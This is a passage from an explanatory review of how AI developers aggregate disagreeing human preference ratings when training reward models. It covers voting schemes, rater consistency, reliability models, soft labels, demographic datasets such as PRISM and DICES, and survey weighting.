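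One solution is to rescale each person's numbers so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This limits exaggeration and removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. As with standardized ratings, if there are only two responses, the rescaled numbers show only which one each person prefers, so Nora and Omar tie. With more responses, the result depends on which ones are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the objection that such a scale is unfair because it treats someone who is happy with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

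Organizers can instead give everyone the same budget, such as 100 points to divide among the statements. Whitfill and Slocum suggest using a fixed budget to collect willingness to pay in the future. But people may not divide their points in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a participant values one statement at 4 and another at 3, and a point has the same effect on either. She does best by putting all 100 points on the first, so her vote shows only which statement matters most to her.

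Quadratic voting discourages this by charging $v^2$ points for $v$ votes on a statement. The first vote costs 1 point, the second another 3 and the third another 5. The same participant now does best with 8 votes on the first statement and 6 on the second, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 points and match the 4-to-3 ratio. In general, with a budget of $B$ points, her best number of votes on statement $j$ is

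$$v_j = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{u_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}}$$

where $u_j$ is how much the statement matters to her and the sum covers all the statements. If everything mattered ten times as much to her, she would cast exactly the same votes. Quadratic voting with equal budgets can therefore reveal the relative strength of each person's preferences, but it assumes, by convention, that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. This is hardest on people with many serious concerns. Someone who cares about only one of ten statements can cast 10 votes on it, while someone who cares equally about all ten can cast only about 3 on each.

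Requiring more points for each additional vote on a statement also gives an advantage to organized groups and people with several accounts. One person needs 100 points to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each need only 10 points in total. Organizers could charge real money instead of points, which would let people who care more spend more, but would again give rich people an advantage.

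## Is disagreement between raters noise or a real difference?

Before weighing people's preferences against each other, a developer needs to know whether their answers reflect preferences. Suppose 100 people each compare responses A and B once, and 60 choose A. Perhaps nobody has a settled view and each person has a 60 percent chance of picking A, or perhaps 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns A the same small reward advantage of about 0.41 in both cases. But training a model to give response A would suit everyone slightly in the first case and overrule 40 people in the second.

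| | Everyone leans 60–40 toward A | 60 firm supporters, 40 firm opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Two different people agree | 52% of the time | About 52% of the time |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 52% of the time | 100% of the time |

Someone with a 60 percent lean toward A picks A twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so their two answers match 52 percent of the time. The two cases differ only in the last row, which can't be measured without asking the same person again.

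Collecting more ratings doesn't settle whether disagreement is noise or a real difference between raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. A persistent split can't be explained by a small sample, but it could still come from 1,000 people who don't differ at all, if each had a 60% chance of answering yes.

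### Why raters disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and as signal if the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Many cases are harder to classify. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A third may have had no opinion until asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind.

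How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. They might remove careless raters, rewrite an ambiguous question, give less weight to opinions formed on the spot, and keep disagreement that comes from differences in values.

By repeating questions, a developer can identify only some of the causes of disagreement. Careless raters and people without opinions tend to change their answers, but someone who clicks 5 every time without reading is consistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people who interpret "helpful" differently can also each be consistent, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

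### How often people repeat their answers

*Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found that researchers rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. A recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal information. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called a response "much" better and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly" better.

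With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. This makes the test data more reliable but leaves out the cases where people found the choice hard.

Even a precise figure of 68 percent would have more than one explanation. If participants had to choose one response each time, and each picked their preferred one 80 percent of the time, they would make the same choice twice 68 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The figure would be the same if 36 percent of the choices were completely firm and the rest were coin flips. Participants could in fact call the responses "about the same", so some of the changes may have been small. More repetitions would separate these explanations. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used such a design, asking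 the same people ten times in two weeks which of several patients should receive the only available kidney. In ten answers, someone who picks their preferred option 80 percent of the time would usually switch at least once, while someone with a firm view never would.

People may be more consistent when the question is closer to a factual one. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were, then rated them again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was only a third of a point. That is also about two-thirds, but repeating a rating on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same side again.

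Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys. In PRISM, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across pairs of very similar prompts rated by the same person, the researchers found that scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases.

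They then classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and reply differed by that much. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all ratings. The classification depended partly on the topic, because the researchers assumed that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. So their finding that every inconsistency on generic content reflected a missing preference largely follows from their definition.

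Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to much the same request in different technical wording. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view. Less consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which is why filtering them out reversed so many majority judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise. But the scale itself may explain part of the relationship, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore have removed some raters who sincerely saw the prompts as less harmful. The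 researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they accept that a person who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

### Agreement statistics and rater reliability

Most datasets have no repeated questions, so researchers measure agreement between raters instead. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

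Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among all the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If raters disagree 30 percent of the time and shuffling would make them disagree 50 percent of the time, alpha is 0.4. Because alpha compares ratings from different people, it can't distinguish undecided raters from two camps with firm, opposing views.

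Patterns across many items are more informative than disagreement on a single item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between variation due to difficult items, variation due to strict or lenient annotators, and consistent patterns in who agrees with whom. In its case study, ambiguous items alone could not explain the disagreement, because individual annotators had stable tendencies and the same people kept agreeing with each other, which random clicking wouldn't produce.

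Reliability models use such patterns to decide whom to trust. The best known is Dawid–Skene, which two statisticians published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has their own error rates. A simple way to start is with the majority label for each item. The software calculates how often each rater matches these labels, recounts the votes with more weight for raters who match more often, and repeats both steps until the results settle. When there are two possible labels and a rater is equally accurate on both, the weight is

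$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the rater's estimated accuracy. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second.

This works well when there is a right answer and some raters are careless. In simulations with adversarial annotators, *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene had the lowest error of the methods tested and that majority voting became much less accurate. Even so, every method ranked the AI systems correctly more than 98.8 percent of the time.

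A consistent minority breaks the assumption that each response has one true label. Suppose 80 percent of raters share one idea of what is offensive, 20 percent share another, and the two groups disagree about 40 percent of responses. Even if the minority raters are careful, they match the majority label only 60 percent of the time, so the model treats them as only slightly better than chance. If two of them disagree with one majority rater about a response, a simple vote would go with the two. But if the model estimates the majority rater's accuracy at 95 percent, that rater's weight is 2.94, compared with 0.81 for the other two combined, and the majority group's label wins. If the groups disagreed about 80 percent of responses, the minority raters' weights would be negative, and their votes would count as evidence for the opposite label.

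In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three similar methods stayed accurate about the majority's opinions but increasingly got the minority's wrong.

Their alternative estimates a separate true label for each group and treats raters as unreliable when they depart from their own group's label, rather than from everyone's. In the simulations, its estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a successor to Dawid–Skene. However, small groups need many more labels. For a 30 percent minority, five labels per item were enough to reach 92 percent accuracy on the minority's opinions, but for a 10 percent minority, even 15 were not.

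The method also requires each rater's group membership, and it still treats raters who sincerely disagree with their own group as unreliable. On real data, it improved predictions of how groups would rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions about offensiveness didn't vary systematically between the demographic groups they used.

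### Keeping the split in the label

A developer can also avoid deciding who is right by using soft labels. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the reward model learns from a target of 0.6 by minimizing

$$-\big[0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that A wins. The minimum is at $p = 0.6$. A label that records only the winner would instead push $p$ toward 1. Training on all 100 votes as separate comparisons has the same effect as the soft label, because the average loss is identical.

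A soft label preserves the size of the split but not its cause, so 0.6 can mean that people are undecided or that they form two groups that disagree. It is also imprecise when there are few raters. If 60 percent of the population prefers A, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, and a majority of the three will prefer B 35 percent of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about roughly half of the posts. In 42.6 percent of the disagreements in the test set, they split only between hate speech and offensive. The researchers describe this as a concentration at the boundary between those two labels, although in most disagreements at least one crowdworker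 had labeled the post normal.

They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately, then averaged the third one's predictions. The first two were about 80 percent accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed and 58 percent accurate where they hadn't. The third scored 83 and 55 percent. But average confidence on the hate/offensive cases they got wrong was 71 percent with majority labels, 65 percent with soft labels and 50 percent with separate predictions.

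Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods recovers what majority voting discards. Their accuracy test can't show this, because it scores the classifiers against majority labels. A classifier that correctly predicted an even split would still be marked wrong on many of these posts. Training with individual judgments makes the model less certain where people disagree, which is better evidence that keeping them helps.

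The annotators had also highlighted the words that influenced their decisions. In 58 percent of the comparisons between annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the highlighted words overlapped, so they are less likely to have misread the posts. But someone could highlight a slur and still waver between the two labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate noise from real differences.

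### Five ways to handle the same disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained language models to compare ways of handling disagreement between raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. A model without safety filters wrote the 1,761 different responses, sometimes with instructions to answer, for example, as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each response had an average of 3.1 raters.

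The raters gave different scores in 85 percent of cases, but this figure treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. The researchers had already excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers.

They used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change compared with no training:

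| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than using only the most common one. They conclude that disagreement between raters contains a useful signal and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

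The results don't show whether disagreement between raters is noise or a real difference. Averaging removes the disagreement, which is what a developer would do if it were noise around a shared opinion, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no single most common rating. If the ratings are 2, 3 and 5, breaking the tie at random is the same as picking one rater at random, which may be why using the most common rating and using a random rater's rating performed so similarly.

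The training sets may also have differed in size. Keeping every toxicity rating gives 5,475, while averaging gives at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Requiring full agreement would leave only about 250. Ali and colleagues note that full agreement leaves fewer examples, but they don't report the sizes or repeat the comparison with training sets of equal size. Size could explain the poor result for full agreement, but probably not the gap between averaging and using the most common rating, since both give one label per response.

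A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent its raters better. If many participants had found blunt answers acceptable, a model that represented them well might score as more toxic. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85 percent agreement, but they didn't ask the participants to judge the trained models.

The comparison of rating scales has similar problems. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on two-point ratings by 0.198. But the participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers to the shorter scales. They dropped every neutral rating from the two-point version, so it had less data as well as less detail.

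Ali and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. They report that men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, where the 18 percent is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of agreeing that a response was toxic, a comparable man would have about a 45 percent chance. Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than white participants.

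The researchers then trained models on an equal number of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These differences suggest that the choice of raters affects the model, but GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to some groups' idea of emotional awareness than to others'.

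Most of the disagreement was probably within these groups. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, white participants and Black participants. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly concludes that much of the variation in labels may come from individuals' reactions to particular items. Researchers can test this further with datasets that record demographics, but a difference between group averages doesn't show that each group has a shared view.

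### When people would accept either response

A split can also come from the question's format. If a participant finds two responses acceptable but has to pick one, the data record a preference for that one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let participants accept as many responses as they liked. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reward model that learns only the most popular answer would treat the other as worse. The researchers call this loss preference-validity compression.

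Twenty Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79 percent of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues argue that these responses reflect different cultural or practical perspectives, and that picking a single winner hides them.

But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each judgment had an independent 65 percent chance of acceptance, at least two of three people would accept a response 72 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of prompts would have more than one such response. The main result is therefore almost exactly what random acceptance would produce. Even when all three people had to accept a response, 21.5 percent of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with about 18 percent expected by chance.

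The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their choices were meaningful. For example, some accepted a second answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate such reasons, so they don't show how common the reasons were. Still, if people split 60–40 between A and B, letting them accept both answers would show whether the 40% who chose B object to A or would be satisfied with either, which a forced choice can't show.

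## What do the public datasets show about who disagrees?

Four public datasets link judgments of AI responses to the people who made them, and they suggest that demographic labels explain a fairly small part of the disagreement. Most preference data can't show whether disagreement follows age, religion or country because it doesn't identify who gave each answer. Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, doesn't identify who made which.

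### The main datasets

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They aimed for at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. They asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Since participants wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same response.

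DICES has fewer conversations but far more raters per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 or 24 detailed questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" counted as judging it unsafe. In one part of the dataset, DICES-350, every rater judged all 350 conversations. The other part, DICES-990, compares raters in the United States and India.

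For Community Alignment, researchers at Meta hired annotators in five countries through a data-labeling platform. The annotators chose the best of four responses, sometimes to their own prompts and sometimes to prompts that other people also saw. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

HUMAINE is the newest of the four. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected it through their employer, Prolific, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. They then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities, or called it a tie.

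| Dataset | People | Countries | Task | Judgments | People per item | Demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Score responses on a slider | 68,371 | Usually 1 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country |
| DICES-350 | 123 | US | Judge safety | 43,050 | 123 | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| DICES-990 | 173 | US, India | Judge safety | 72,104 | 60–70 | Age, gender, ethnicity, country |
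| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Choose the best of four | 233,319 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, country |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US, UK | Compare two models | 119,890 | 1 | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |

The DICES figures include 32 raters whose work the researchers later judged unreliable. Without them, DICES-350 has 104 raters.

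### What divides people

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of them, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they thought political correctness was suppressing. One participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

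Participants were split over whether an AI should seem human. Of the 229 who raised the subject, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent didn't, and the rest had mixed or unclear views. Safety restrictions also divided people, with 65 percent of the 162 who mentioned them in favor and 23 percent against. These figures leave out everyone who didn't mention the subject, and the average answer was only 40 words long, so we can't tell from them how the whole sample would have voted. Sorting the answers also took some judgment, and two people who did it independently reached a kappa of 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

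Many participants attached conditions to their wishes, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". A choice between two responses can't record a condition like that.

People's backgrounds also affected what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age and religion were related to which of 22 topics people discussed in PRISM. Of these relationships, 11 percent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Women and nonbinary people discussed gender more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Some differences in how groups score models may therefore come from what they asked. But even people who entered near-identical prompts differed in which responses they preferred. One such prompt was "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven nonreligious participants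 asked.

In DICES, ordinary raters were more permissive than experts. For 30 percent of the conversations in DICES-350, an in-house safety expert judged the reply unsafe but most raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4 percent. A model trained on the majority's labels would be more permissive than one trained on the expert's.

### How much demographic labels explain

In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered enthusiastically. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the other 8 were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters. They suggest that a history of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reference to lynching.

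Even here, race accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in whether these 48 people called the reply unsafe. More than a third of the white raters agreed with the majority of Black raters, and almost a third of the Black raters disagreed with that majority. Since Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, a typical one may well show a smaller racial difference.

They also analyzed about 101,000 ratings from both parts of DICES. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together explained 28 percent of the variation in safety ratings. Demographics alone probably explain considerably less, because phase made the largest difference, and the last phase used different conversations and raters from the first two. Adding the identity of each rater and conversation raised the share explained to 60 percent, partly because some conversations were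 worse than others. The remaining 40 percent came from particular people's reactions to particular conversations, or from noise. A model with only the identities of the rater and conversation explained 59 percent.

Homan and colleagues then tested whether combinations of traits matter more than single ones. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. But East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. The researchers conclude that such combinations play a major role, but allowing the effect of race to vary with the other factors raised the share of variation explained only from 28.1 to 29.7 percent. Combinations may matter a lot for a few groups but add little to predictions overall.

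Estimates for those groups are also uncertain. The data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, and ten Indigenous raters. Many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, and the analysis had no separate term for country, so an apparent ethnic difference may partly be a difference between countries. Age had a clearer effect than race or gender, with safe ratings changing by about 35 percent per generation. However, the paper's text and the caption of its graph contradict each other on whether older raters were stricter.

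The differences between groups in PRISM's written answers were modest. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly, supportive AI. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. A 12-point gap between two groups of equal size would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in who asks for friendliness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe this analysis as exploratory, and some of the many differences they tested could be due to chance.

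In HUMAINE, model rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

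Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because a small change in preference moves a model several places when its competitors are close. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Younger and older participants may also have chosen different topics. Politics may have mattered so little because more than 70 percent of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sports and technology. HUMAINE's analysis can't show whether combinations of traits matter, because it adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

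PRISM's regional rankings need similar caution. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. But the top-ranked model also varied between random samples of 100 participants, so a small regional group could produce an unusual ranking by chance.

How much background matters also depends on the task. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people preferred responses edited to reduce risk over the originals 66.8 percent of the time. The odds of preferring the edited response were half as high for native speakers of South Asian languages as for native English speakers. If a native English speaker had a 67 percent chance of preferring it, an otherwise similar native speaker of a South Asian language would have a 50 percent chance.

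By contrast, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports little difference between demographic groups. Its 550 raters, ten per scenario, chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, and all groups were about equally likely to choose the action that showed a given trait. This is an average over many scenarios, so two groups could still disagree about individual ones.

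Demographics can affect a panel's decision even if they are poor predictors of any one person's preferences. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings from PRISM's UK and US samples to simulate panels that each picked one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample rated poorly. In the US sample, all-male panels tended to make worse choices for everyone else. All-white panels made better choices than representative ones for the sample as a whole, but worse choices for nonwhite participants. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the US sample came first only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it alongside three others.

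### Preferences that the responses can't reveal

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the responses it sees, as was the case with OpenAI's rankings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every response on offer is secular, the votes won't show how many people wanted a religious one, no matter how many people vote.

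To find out how often this happens, Meta's researchers compared people's preferences with models' responses. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

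The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. On the first dimension, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. A participant's score was the average of their choices, excluding any choice of the default reply.

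In all five countries, participants' scores centered on the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Fifty-nine percent of participants were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models.

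Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each participant's score would rest on about seven choices. The scores of people who picked at random among the three prepared responses would then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores averaged about three times as many prompts, so noise would spread them less. People also chose from responses that the researchers had written to express opposite values, while the models wrote their own. But noise can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

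People usually compare at most four responses at a time. On average, a set of four from one model contained at least one traditional response only 15 percent of the time, and at least one response with survival values 30 percent of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help.

The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They asked a single model to write all four responses at once and to "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent.

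They then tested whether this helps a model learn different values, using PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that Llama wrote together when asked for variety. GPT-4o picked the winners according to a chosen value, such as traditionalism, and the researchers trained two Llama models on the results with several methods, including DPO. After training on either of the first two sets, the models expressed the chosen value better than their untrained versions only about half the time, which is close to chance. After training on the responses written together, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

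GPT-4o both picked the winners and graded the trained models, and it made mistakes on 14 to 22 percent of a hand-labeled test set. The comparison is still fair because GPT-4o did both jobs for all three sets. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value from such data, but not that people who hold the value would like the result. Two-fifths of the response sets still had no traditional response, and the data will still lack any value that the model doesn't include when it generates responses.

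PRISM and HUMAINE may also understate how much groups disagree, because they used models' ordinary responses, which vary little in the values they express. Groups with different values may rate such responses alike.

### Who and what the datasets miss

Even ten people per prompt are too few to compare groups. With five people from each of two groups, a gap of 60 percentage points could arise by chance even if the groups had identical preferences. DICES-350 has many more raters per conversation, but only about eight for each combination of age group and ethnicity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns that publishing demographic data doesn't guarantee enough people in each subgroup for reliable estimates.

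PRISM, DICES and HUMAINE are almost entirely in English, and their paid online participants may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM's participants came from only one African country and two South American ones. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare anonymous models. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89 percent of its data is in French.

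Researchers often use country as a stand-in for culture. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to build reward models for seven countries, including Chile and South Africa. *PALMs* (2026) translated the non-English data in Community Alignment into English, then trained one model per country, with 192,696 preference pairs for India alone. Translation made the countries easier to compare, but it may have removed differences in tone that affected people's choices.

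A single model for India also can't represent disagreements among Indians. YouGov found people with opposing values in every country it surveyed, and Wu and Bodhwani show how a national average can hide such differences. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences would match the national figure of 50 percent but be wrong about both groups.

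More detailed profiles would help, but they would also make participants easier to identify. PRISM links each participant's religion, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth to their description of their own values and their conversations about subjects such as abortion. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for identifying details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. To protect anonymity in DICES, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "other" category with three people who had given a different answer or none. Raters in this category were 2.6 times as likely as white raters not to call a conversation safe, but the combined figure can't show whether the Middle Eastern and North African raters account for the difference.

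## How should groups be weighted, and can the panel be chosen afterwards?

A developer who knows which groups disagree still has to decide how much each group counts. Survey researchers use weights, which multiply each person's influence on the result. A newer approach is to train a model to predict each rater's answer, so the developer can decide after training whose predictions to count.

### Weighting a sample to match a population

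Suppose 100 people vote on whether a reply is acceptable. Group 1 has 80 of them, and 70 percent approve. Group 2 has 20, and 30 percent approve. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the overall figure of 62 percent gives group 1 too much influence. The usual correction is to give each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

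| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Approvals | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Weight | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | |
| Weighted approvals | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Approval falls to 50 percent, but the result is less precise because half of it now depends on only 20 people. If two of them changed their minds in the same direction, weighted approval would move by 5 points, compared with 2 points without weights. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures this loss:

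$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = 64$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$. The weighted result is as precise as one from 64 people split evenly between the groups.

This is a rule of thumb. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish had in mind weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, and that unequal weights can sometimes make a survey more precise. *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency*, part of the documentation for the statistics package svyweight, recommends calculating standard errors from the survey's full design because they are more valid.

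To train a reward model with weights, a developer multiplies each person's part of the loss by that person's weight:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{N_i}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\, D_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$D_i$ is the set of comparisons from person $i$, and $N_i$ is its size. If the 100 people had each chosen between two responses and split in the same way, the unweighted loss would give the more popular response a reward advantage of 0.49, and the weighted loss would give it none. Neither result represents either group well, because both average the groups' preferences and weighting only changes whose preferences dominate.

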